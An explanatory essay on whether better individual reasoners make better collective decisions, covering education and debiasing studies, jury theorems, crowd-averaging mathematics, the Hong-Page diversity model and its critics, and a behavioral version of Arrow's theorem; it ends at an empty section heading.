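# Does making individuals better reasoners improve collective decisions?

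## What counts as a better reasoner and a better collective decision

Juries, committees, electorates and panels of experts combine the judgments of several people into one decision. Several fields study how well they do this. Philosophers treat it within social epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as the study of how people find out what is true when they depend on others. Psychologists run experiments on groups, economists build models of voting, and political scientists compare more and less knowledgeable voters. Much of this work bears on whether a group decides better when its members become better reasoners.

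Suppose a town committee of five must decide whether to renew a speed-camera scheme. The town put its cameras at the ten junctions with the most crashes in the previous year. Crashes there then fell by a fifth, and the town has already spent £200,000, so all five members lean towards renewal. Both of their reasons are weak. Junctions picked for an unusually bad year tend to have fewer crashes the next year even without cameras, an effect called regression to the mean. The town cannot get the £200,000 back, so this sunk cost is no reason to spend more.

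If all five members take a course on reasoning and learn to recognize both mistakes, they will probably judge this evidence better. Whether the committee will make better decisions in general also depends on other things, such as whether the members share their remaining mistakes, how they combine their views, and whether speed cameras have become a matter of party loyalty.

### Four ways to improve a reasoner

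Training a skill, for example through a course, can raise individual accuracy, meaning how close one person's judgments come to the truth on average. So can gaining general cognitive ability, getting more information, or using a better tool. These four changes differ in how hard they are to bring about and how long the gains last.

Cognitive ability means performance on tests of reasoning, such as intelligence tests, tests of numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers) and cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

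The strongest evidence that anything raises scores on such tests comes from studies of schooling. People with more education score higher, but that could be because cleverer children stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, and included only studies with some way of separating this explanation from an effect of schooling itself. The studies used three designs, and the estimates differ a good deal between them. All estimates are in IQ points (mean 100, standard deviation 15).

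| Design | Whom the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier intelligence | People with more and less education, adjusting for a test they took when young | 1.2 points |
| Policy change | People whom a change in the school-leaving age did and did not affect | 2.1 points |
| School-entry cutoff | Children whose birthdays fall on either side of the cutoff date | 5.2 points |

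The largest figure deserves the most caution because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed the school-entry children into adulthood, and because the gains in that design were larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The smallest figure, which mostly concerns later education, has a different problem. If the early test is noisy, two teenagers with the same score can differ in real ability, and the abler one is more likely to go on to university. Part of university's apparent effect is then a difference that already existed. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this objection and discusses whether higher education raises intelligence at all. The policy-change estimates avoid this problem because the law, not the pupil, decided who stayed on. The estimated gains also showed no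 sign of fading with age. Schooling therefore seems to raise test performance by perhaps two points a year for adolescents who would otherwise have left.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their work or health, let alone their contribution to a committee. They also could not tell whether the gains from successive years of education add up.

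Training in specific skills can have much larger effects on those skills. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 students in other philosophy classes at the same university. The class covered the speed-camera committee's two mistakes and three others: inferring causes from correlations, ignoring the best alternative use of one's money or time, and expecting a run of luck to even out. Students read short arguments and rated from 1 to 7 how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion. On the sunk-cost argument, which deserves a 1, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others stayed at about 5.5. Trained students improved on every rule except the one about luck, where nearly everyone did well from the start. They still rated two sound arguments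 about as highly as before, so they had not simply become more sceptical.

Sixteen months later the trained students still did better on new questions. But only 94 of the 397 students answered that last survey, the students had chosen their own classes, and the tests had the same format throughout. Across the field the gains are smaller. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials with an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. They judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias. In Springer Nature Communities' *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, members of the same team add that educational games did better than lectures, and that making decisions and getting immediate feedback seemed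 to matter most. That fits the success of a full semester of practice. There is some evidence, but not much, that the skill carries over to real decisions. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found few studies that checked whether training lasts and only one that checked whether it transfers.

Giving people information is easier than improving their skill, but it helps with fewer questions. Crash records from junctions without cameras would improve the committee's judgment of this scheme only. People also do not always accept what others tell them. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations only modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

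A tool improves what people produce without improving their own reasoning. Examples include calculators, checklists, statistical formulas and AI advisers, meaning AI systems that people consult before making their own judgments. Tools can work immediately, without a semester of practice, but the gain usually disappears when people stop using the tool. If all five members of a committee consult the same tool, its mistakes also affect all five judgments.

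### Three standards for a group decision

The most natural standard is crowd accuracy, which is how close a group's pooled judgment comes to the truth. It applies to any question with a true answer, such as how many crashes the cameras will prevent.

A group can also fail by being inconsistent. Suppose three members rank three options. Ann ranks cameras first, speed bumps second and doing nothing last. Ben ranks speed bumps first, doing nothing second and cameras last. Cara ranks doing nothing first, cameras second and speed bumps last. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three members prefer cameras to speed bumps, two prefer speed bumps to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to cameras, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Teaching the members to reason better wouldn't fix this, because none of them has reasoned badly.

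People also often want a group to agree, because members who accept a decision will carry it out. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to hold a view. On one account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls summativism, a group believes something when all or nearly all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert holds that the members need only jointly commit to the view, so a committee can hold an opinion that few of its members privately share. Polarization is the opposite trend, in which the beliefs of opposed groups move further apart.

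Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Five people who have read the same faulty report can all agree and be wrong. It is also unclear whether good reasoners ought to agree. Some philosophers hold that when two equally competent people disagree, each should become less confident. Thomas Kelly replies that if only one of them has responded well to the evidence, that person need not give the other's opinion equal weight.

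All of this assumes the members want the same thing, and often they don't. The five may agree that the cameras will prevent two serious injuries a year and that the money would otherwise keep the library open on Saturdays, yet still vote three to two because they weigh injuries and library hours differently. Better reasoning can resolve a dispute about facts without settling what to do, and it may show members that they disagree about more than they had thought.

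Better individual reasoning can leave everyone worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two departments each choose between restraint and overspending. If both show restraint, each gets a benefit of 3. If both overspend, each gets 1. If only one overspends, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each department gains 1 by overspending, whatever the other does, so two departments that reason correctly about their own interests end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

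### Scoring people and pooling their judgments

Many judgments are given as probabilities, which are usually graded with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better. A committee member who says there is an 80% chance that crashes will fall scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone who gives 80% on two questions and is right about one averages 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

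Error correlation is the degree to which people are wrong on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. (It can also be negative, when one person tends to be too high where the other is too low.) Imagine that Ann, Ben and Cara each estimate four quantities and miss by 10 every time:

| Question | Ann's error | Ben's error | Error of Ann and Ben's average | Cara's error | Error of Ann and Cara's average |
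|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | +10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara give equally accurate, unbiased estimates. Ben's errors have a correlation of 1 with Ann's, so averaging their estimates gains nothing. Cara's errors have a correlation of 0 with Ann's, so averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error. A group's accuracy therefore depends on how its members' errors are correlated, which no test of a single member can measure.

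A collective decision also depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns members' judgments or votes into one group judgment. If five members estimate the cost of a new crossing at 90, 100, 100, 110 and 400 thousand pounds, the mean is 160 thousand and the median, the middle value, is 100 thousand. If the town has 150 thousand to spend, a committee that goes by the mean will reject the crossing as too expensive, while one that takes a vote will find it affordable by four to one, even though the members' reasoning is the same in both cases.

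### Choosing better members and improving the ones there are

Researchers often compare groups of able people with groups of less able people, but these comparisons don't by themselves show what would happen if the less able group became more able. Groups whose members score well on tests usually differ from other groups in other ways, such as education, income or interest in the task, and any of these could account for better decisions. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob faced the same problem when studying the effects of schooling on individuals.

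Replacing members also changes the mix of people in a group. A town that replaces its committee with the five highest scorers may end up with five engineers from one university, who know a great deal but overlook the same things. Training the existing five keeps the shopkeeper and the nurse, who know things the engineers don't. But training can also make people more alike if they all learn the same habits from the same course. A comparison between groups can therefore mislead in either direction. To answer the question directly, a study must raise the ability or skill of some groups and leave similar ones alone.

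### Three answers

The most familiar view, which many scientists and educators hold in some form, is that ignorance and poor reasoning are the problem, so better reasoners would almost automatically make better collective decisions. *Change my mind* (Swaryandini and colleagues, University of Queensland, 2025) links bias to echo chambers and conspiracy theories. On this view, the speed-camera committee needs little more than its course. The view is plausible for mistakes like the sunk-cost error, which most untrained students in the study by Bishop and colleagues made. It is less plausible if it assumes that the public is generally gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with about 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news. If anything, they were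 too ready to doubt the true stories.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues instead that people use reasoning skill to defend their own side's views. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) point out that one citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate but may have a large effect on that citizen's friendships and job. An oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who voices alarm about warming risks being shunned by colleagues, and so does an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both are personally better off believing what their peers believe, and skilled reasoners are better at finding arguments for those beliefs. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person believes what suits them individually. Psychologists use the term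 motivated reasoning for the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants.

Kahan and colleagues offered this as a provisional explanation and later tested it in experiments. But they compared people who already differed in numeracy and did not raise anyone's, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. If Kahan is right, the committee's course will help as long as speed cameras are a dull technical matter, and may stop helping once the cameras divide the parties.

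The remaining answer concerns logic more than psychology. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) examine the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. If both halves are true, the rules for good individual reasoning and the rules for good group reasoning are logically independent, meaning that neither set follows from the other, though they may still be related in practice. Economists knew the first half well from the prisoner's dilemma and from a theorem by Kenneth Arrow that generalizes the circular majority described above. The three philosophers defend the more surprising second half with a model of scientists who share their results. They find the thesis true on some definitions of rationality and false on others.

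Writers disagree about how much of this happens outside models. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the thesis in theory but urge scepticism when someone explains a real group's success by its members' irrationality. In *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, Wei Dai says that improving either individual or group rationality generally improves the other, though the two sometimes conflict. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rational Me or We* (2009) that better institutions for combining what people know matter more than training people to reason well alone.

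## How averages and majority votes use individual accuracy

Majority votes and averages combine individual judgments by simple arithmetic, so we can calculate how much a gain in individual accuracy improves the group's accuracy. The size of the effect depends heavily on which mistakes the individuals stop making.

### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first such calculation, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the odds that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1.

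If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The calculation for eleven voters works the same way, adding the probabilities of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct votes.

| Accuracy of each voter | Accuracy of a majority of 11 | Accuracy of a majority of 101 |
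|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | over 0.999 |

With eleven voters, raising each one's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the majority's from about 0.75 to 0.92, a gain of 17 points. With 101 voters, the same improvement adds only 2 points because the majority was already right nearly every time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) remark that education appears inessential in this classical framework. But when voters do worse than a coin toss, as in the top row of the table, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

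The independence assumption is the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other but does not make them independent, because the voters have usually seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot room. If the evidence is misleading, many of them will be misled at once. The speed-camera committee had this problem before its course, when all five members overlooked regression to the mean.

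Dietrich and Spiekermann address this by letting accuracy vary with the question. They assume that voters are independent once we hold fixed everything that influences them all, and that voters tend to be competent, meaning that questions they tend to get right are at least as common as questions that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups then still do better, but even a huge group remains fallible because it can be no more accurate than its members' shared evidence allows.

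How much better individual reasoning improves a majority vote depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose that 80% of the questions a town votes on are straightforward, and each voter gets those right with probability 0.7. On the other 20%, the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. The average voter is right 62% of the time. A very large electorate gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time.

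Suppose course A raises everyone's accuracy on the straightforward questions from 0.7 to 0.8. Individuals then get 70% of all questions right, but the electorate stays at 80% because it was already getting the straightforward ones right. Course B teaches people to answer half of the misleading questions as well as they answer the straightforward ones. Individuals improve only to 66%, but the electorate improves to 90%. A course on regression to the mean resembles course B, since it corrects a mistake that almost everybody makes.

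Condorcet also assumed equally able voters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in ability the main threat to the idea that bigger groups do better. If an engineer is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, all independently, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the engineer alone. Improving the colleagues makes the majority more accurate, but it only matches the engineer once each colleague is right 75% of the time.

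### Averages

For questions with a numerical answer, there is an exact relation between individual accuracy and crowd accuracy. Call the true value T, the guesses x₁ to xₙ, and their mean c. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the person's guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − c) + (c − T)

Square both sides and average over all the people. The squares of the two parts remain, plus a cross term, 2(c − T) times the average of (xᵢ − c). That average is zero, because the distances above the mean balance the distances below it. Rearranging gives

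(c − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. The social scientist Scott Page and the economist Lu Hong call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that it is Pythagoras's theorem in another form. Since variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error cannot exceed the average squared error of its members.

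Here are three pairs of guesses at a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Variance of the guesses | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 90 and 92 | 82 | 1 | 81 |
| 80 and 160 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

From the first row to the second, the two people's errors fall from 20 each to 10 and 8, but their mean goes from exactly right to 9 too low. The guesses in the first row bracket the truth, with one on each side of it, while both guesses in the second row are too low. In *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, Larrick, Mannes and Soll explain the basic logic of wise crowds by saying that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth.

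Romaniega shows that the accuracy and diversity terms in the identity can't be treated as independent ways to improve a crowd, because both come from the same guesses and changing one generally changes the other. In the third row, the guesses are four times as diverse as in the first, yet the crowd is worse. Page mistakenly said in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is low, though he warns in his book *The Diversity Bonus* against picking the most diverse group. Improving average individual accuracy lowers the crowd's largest possible error, which increasing diversity does not guarantee. But the crowd's actual error can still rise when individuals improve. In the example, the largest possible error fell from 400 to 82, while the actual error rose from 0 to 81.

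### Error correlation

A pair of guesses can bracket the truth by luck. To see what happens over many questions, suppose that everyone's guesses are right on average, that each person's errors have standard deviation s, and that any two people's errors have correlation r. Add up the errors of n people. The variance of the total is ns² from the individuals plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error of their mean:

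s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the group grows, the term with n shrinks towards zero and s²r stays the same. The table gives the typical error of the mean, which is the square root of this formula, before and after a course. The course cuts individual error from 10 to 8 in both right-hand columns, and in the last one it also makes people think more alike.

| Group size | Before: s = 10, r = 0.1 | After: s = 8, r = 0.1 | After: s = 8, r = 0.6 |
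|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

If r, the correlation between people's errors, doesn't change, the crowd's error falls by the full 20% at every size. If r rises to 0.6, a crowd of 100 better reasoners has an error of 6.2, compared with 3.3 for 100 worse reasoners. At that correlation, averaging 100 people reduces error less than averaging two equally accurate people whose errors are independent.

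For 100 people, the gain disappears once r passes about 0.16, well short of 0.6. For a committee of five, the threshold is about 0.30, because much of a small group's error still comes from individual bad luck. In a very large crowd only s²r matters, so a 56% rise in r cancels a 20% cut in individual error. If r starts above 0.64, the gain always survives, because people's errors are already so similar that r, which cannot exceed 1, has too little room to rise.

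Taking the same course, using the same AI adviser, or hearing each other's guesses before making their own can raise r. But training can also lower r if it removes a mistake that people used to share.

The formula leaves out shared bias, which is where training can help most. Suppose the 100 untrained people also guess 5 too high on average. Averaging doesn't remove that bias, so their mean has a typical error of 6.0, which combines the bias of 5 with the 3.3 in the table. A course that removes only the bias cuts each person's typical error from 11.2 to 10, about a tenth, and cuts the crowd's from 6.0 to 3.3, nearly half. Averaging already cancels most of the errors that people make separately, so training that reduces those errors helps a crowd much less than training that removes a shared one.

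In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derive a general condition for a crowd to be wise, which allows for biases, unequal skill and any pattern of correlations. They also find that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', so a less skilled judge is sometimes the better choice. For example, Ann's and Ben's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.9, while Dora's errors have a standard deviation of 14 and are unrelated to Ann's. Averaging Ann's judgments with Ben's gives a typical error of 9.7, and averaging them with Dora's gives 8.6.

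They also conclude that a weighted average of a crowd's judgments is almost always preferable to picking its single best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. They reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had deliberately biased people's bets on sports results. The crowd still did better than its members, but it was not particularly accurate. "Wise" in this literature often means only that a crowd beats a member picked at random.

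### Teams that search for a solution

Some groups build on one another's solutions instead of voting or averaging. Engineers designing an engine, for example, may take one member's best design and see whether anyone can improve it. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this process in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organization that tests 1,000 job applicants and can hire 20. They argue that, under some conditions, it should hire 20 at random rather than 20 of the highest scorers.

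In their simulation, 2,000 possible solutions are arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver, or agent, is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. Then it tries 4 places ahead, then 11, and continues in rotation until none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a team, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value.

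Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random agents reached 94.53. The gap narrowed with teams of twenty (93.78 against 94.72) and widened with step sizes up to 20 (93.52 against 96.08). The best agents tended to have the same step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. The random teams also benefited from how little ability varies in this model. In one run described by Hong and Page, the best agent working alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3.

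Hong and Page compare ways of choosing a team, but the figures from that run can also be used to calculate the effect of improving its members. Ten random agents averaged 85.6 individually and scored 94.7 as a team. If they all learned the best agent's method, each would score 87.3 alone. The team would also score 87.3, because ten copies of an agent get stuck exactly where one does. The average individual score would rise by almost 2 points, while the team's score would fall by more than 7. If each agent had instead learned a method that no one else in the team had, the team would probably have improved too.

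Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their simulation. It assumes that no agent makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that whenever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution another can improve on it, and that one agent is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, if the teams drawn from the pool are large enough, a random team will beat a team of the top performers. Page later wrote that the claim was true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true.

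The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both parts. She gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, in which two solutions have equal value and agents can move between them without making progress. Forbidding ties repairs this, but in her view the repaired theorem has almost no content. With a pool of six agents, the proof is roughly equivalent to rolling a die. Fifty rolls pick a random team of fifty, which will almost certainly include all six agents. The best fifty of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best agent. The assumptions guarantee that the team with all six always finds the best solution and that the fifty copies do not always find it. Employers can't choose from many copies of the same person, so Thompson concludes that the theorem is no help with hiring.

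She reproduced the simulation's results but disputed the explanation. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve algorithms. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, teams chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better than random ones. But when she built such teams of ten, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She added that Hong and Page's measure of diversity counts how often two agents' lists disagree, so one could as easily call it hostility and advise employers to hire people who dislike each other.

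Several writers defended the model. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, rejects the randomness explanation and says the dispute shows the need for a clearer measure of diversity. The strongest evidence for Singer's view comes from Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They reran the simulation on 1,000 random circles, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They then built teams, without any randomness, to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these beat the random teams by a clear margin. Hong and Page's measure missed this kind of diversity because it compares agents two at a time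 and takes account of the order of their steps.

Grim and colleagues' more damaging finding is that the "best" agents in Hong and Page's model are mostly lucky. Every circle of solutions is random, so an agent that does best on one circle does no better than others on the next. A real expert on fuel efficiency, by contrast, can judge next year's cars as well as this year's. Grim and colleagues therefore made the circles smoother, giving neighbouring solutions similar values. Agents that did well on one circle then did well on others too, and beyond a certain smoothness the team of the best agents narrowly beat the random team (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). The more diverse random team did better again when agents could choose from a much wider range of step sizes. Random teams also did better when teams were larger, and teams of the best agents did better when they were smaller.

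Romaniega rejects all the defences and proves an opposing theorem. It assumes that one member of the diverse team makes things worse in just one situation, and that the team stops when two members keep undoing each other's changes. The able team then wins. This theorem depends on its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does, but it shows how much their result rests on the assumption that no member ever makes things worse. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that they can't reliably show when diversity beats ability, which seems right. The simulation does show that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, and Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks use it this way to defend the independence thesis. Mayo-Wilson points out that this can't be a general rule, since a coach picking a relay team should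 simply pick the fastest runners.

### Small crowds of good judges

If ability and diversity both matter, a natural compromise is to average the estimates of a few of the best judges. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) reported four studies of well-chosen groups of three to six experts in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*. In 2014 they found, using simulations and 90 existing data sets, that the average of five knowledgeable judges was very accurate across a wide range of settings.

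So few people can be enough because, when people make similar mistakes, adding more people helps little and individual accuracy matters more. For example, in a crowd of 100 people whose individual error is 10, the five best might have an error of 7. By the correlation formula, if errors correlate at 0.3, the average of the five has a typical error of 4.6, compared with 5.5 for all 100. If errors correlate at only 0.1, the full crowd does better, with an error of 3.3 compared with 3.7 for the five. The five also have to be as accurate as they appear. If they did well last time partly by luck and their true error is 9, then even with a correlation of 0.3 their average has a typical error of 6.0, and the whole crowd is the better choice.

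Small groups may also have an advantage when choosing between options. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) describes research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, who concluded that groups of about five to seven are likely to beat larger ones on questions such as who will win an election or which illness a patient has. This can happen when some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One person is then right 60% of the time overall, a majority of five 63%, and a majority of eleven just under 62%. A huge crowd is right only 50% of the time, because it gets every hard question wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumption fails here because nothing balances the hard questions. Better reasoning would greatly help the huge crowd if it raised individual accuracy on the hard questions from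 40% to just above 50%, but raising accuracy on the easy ones from 80% to 90% would make no difference.

One can also choose judges by what each adds to the group rather than by their own scores. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured how much each of 1,233 judges contributed to the crowd's forecasts of almost 200 current events. Dropping the judges who made the crowd worse and weighting the others beat an unweighted average. A judge with a mediocre score can still help the group, as Dora helped Ann.

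The largest of these studies took a broader sample of questions. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 topics, from the age of buildings to the likely winners of Academy Awards. They took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice as its answer to the rest. On a single question the crowd did only modestly better than its typical member, ranking on average at the 66th percentile for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice. Over all 20 questions on a topic, however, it ranked at the 86th or 87th percentile. Individuals who did brilliantly on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was fairly good nearly every time. (It did worse when people could see its current consensus before they answered.)

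The crowd's advantage also varied with the topic. On retail prices, where hardly anyone was consistently good, the crowd ranked 32 percentile points higher over the whole topic than on single questions. On the populations of countries it ranked only 13 points higher, because some people reliably knew the answers and the crowd could not beat them. A select crowd should therefore work better for populations than for prices. Before using one, it is useful to check whether the people who did best last time do best again.

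## When more rational voters make a worse group decision

In Hong and Page's simulation, a team of problem solvers did worse when all its members learned the same good method. A group can also do worse because of its aggregation rule, even if its members don't become more alike. It can become less consistent or less accurate, and one can happen without the other. A group that sometimes contradicts itself can still be right more often than a perfectly consistent group, which can even be wrong every time.

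### A correction that makes the majority inconsistent

Miller and Rachmilevitch (2012), in *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem*, ask whether more rational individuals make a more rational society. They use "rational" to mean consistent, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z.

In their example, Alice ranks three options x, y, z, and Bob ranks them z, x, y. Carol's preferences are circular, since she prefers x to z, z to y, and y to x. When someone points this out, she still prefers y to x but reverses both of her preferences involving z, which gives her the ranking y, z, x. The table shows each voter's choice from each pair.

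| Pair | Alice | Bob | Carol before | Majority before | Carol after | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | x | y | x | y | x |
| y or z | y | z | z | z | y | y |
| x or z | x | z | x | x | z | z |

Before the correction, the majority ranks the options x, z, y, which is consistent. Afterwards it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, although all three voters are now consistent.

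Whoever sets the order of the votes can now choose the winner. If the group votes first between x and y and then between the winner and z, z wins. Starting with y and z makes x the winner, and starting with x and z makes y the winner. Before Carol's correction, x won in any order. Miller and Rachmilevitch warn that someone could manipulate a group by helping its members correct their mistakes.

The harm in this example depends on how Carol corrects herself. Three options can be ranked consistently in six ways, and any of the five rankings she didn't choose would have kept the majority consistent, including the three that change only one of her opinions. As a rough estimate of the odds, suppose that Carol starts with the same circle and is equally likely to move to any of the six rankings, and that Alice and Bob are equally likely to hold any of the six. Of the 216 equally likely cases, Carol's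 correction makes a circular majority consistent in 66 and a consistent majority circular in 6. Real opinions aren't random, so this is only weak evidence about actual committees, but a correction can be much more likely to help a group than to hurt it. Miller and Rachmilevitch prove only that harm is possible and don't estimate how often it happens.

They do prove that the problem isn't special to majority voting. Their theorem covers every rule that turns the preferences of two or more people over three or more options into a group preference. The rule must accept any combination of individual preferences, including circular ones, and must compare every pair of options, though it may declare a tie. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

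- **Monotonicity:** if every member's new preferences are at least as rational as the old ones, the group's are too.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members compare x and y, and not on what they think of z.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose every preference the group automatically adopts.

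The theorem holds for any measure of rationality that ranks consistent preferences above inconsistent ones. All four conditions are needed. Majority voting fails only monotonicity, a dictatorship fails only the last condition, and a rule that ranks all options as tied fails only weak Pareto.

The paper's title refers to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which concerns people whose preferences are already consistent. Arrow proved that no procedure meeting certain conditions can always derive a group ranking from such preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). Miller and Rachmilevitch drop the assumption that individuals are consistent and don't require the group always to be consistent. They require only that the group not get worse when its members improve, but even this requirement turns out to be too strong.

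### How the proof works

Suppose a rule met all four conditions. Call a set of voters decisive if, whenever all of them prefer one option to another, the group does too, whatever everybody else thinks. Miller and Rachmilevitch first show that any set of voters that can win on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees is decisive on every pair.

Weak Pareto makes the set of all voters decisive, and non-dictatorship means that no single voter is decisive. So the smallest decisive set has at least two members. Let Alice be one of them, let Bob stand for the other members, and let Carol stand for everyone outside the set. As at the end of the example, Alice ranks the options x > y > z, Bob ranks them z > x > y, and Carol ranks them y > z > x.

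Alice and Bob are decisive together and both prefer x to y, so the group does too. Only Bob prefers z to y, and Bob's side is too small to be decisive, so the group does not prefer z to y. If the group is consistent, it must therefore prefer x to z. But only Alice prefers x to z, so she has won against everyone else, which makes her a dictator and contradicts the fourth condition.

This argument needs the group to be consistent, and monotonicity guarantees that it is. If the group were inconsistent, it would stay inconsistent when the voters became less rational. It would therefore be inconsistent when Alice has the circle x over y, y over z, z over x, and Bob has the opposite circle. If Carol shares Alice's circle, Bob cannot win on any pair. Ties on all three pairs would make the group consistent, so Alice and Carol must win at least one pair, which makes them decisive together. The same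 reasoning with Carol sharing Bob's circle makes Bob and Carol decisive together.

If Carol goes back to the ranking y, z, x, then Alice and Carol both prefer y to z and z to x, and Bob and Carol both prefer y to x. The group therefore ranks the options y, z, x. This ranking is consistent, which contradicts the supposition.

### Ways around the theorem

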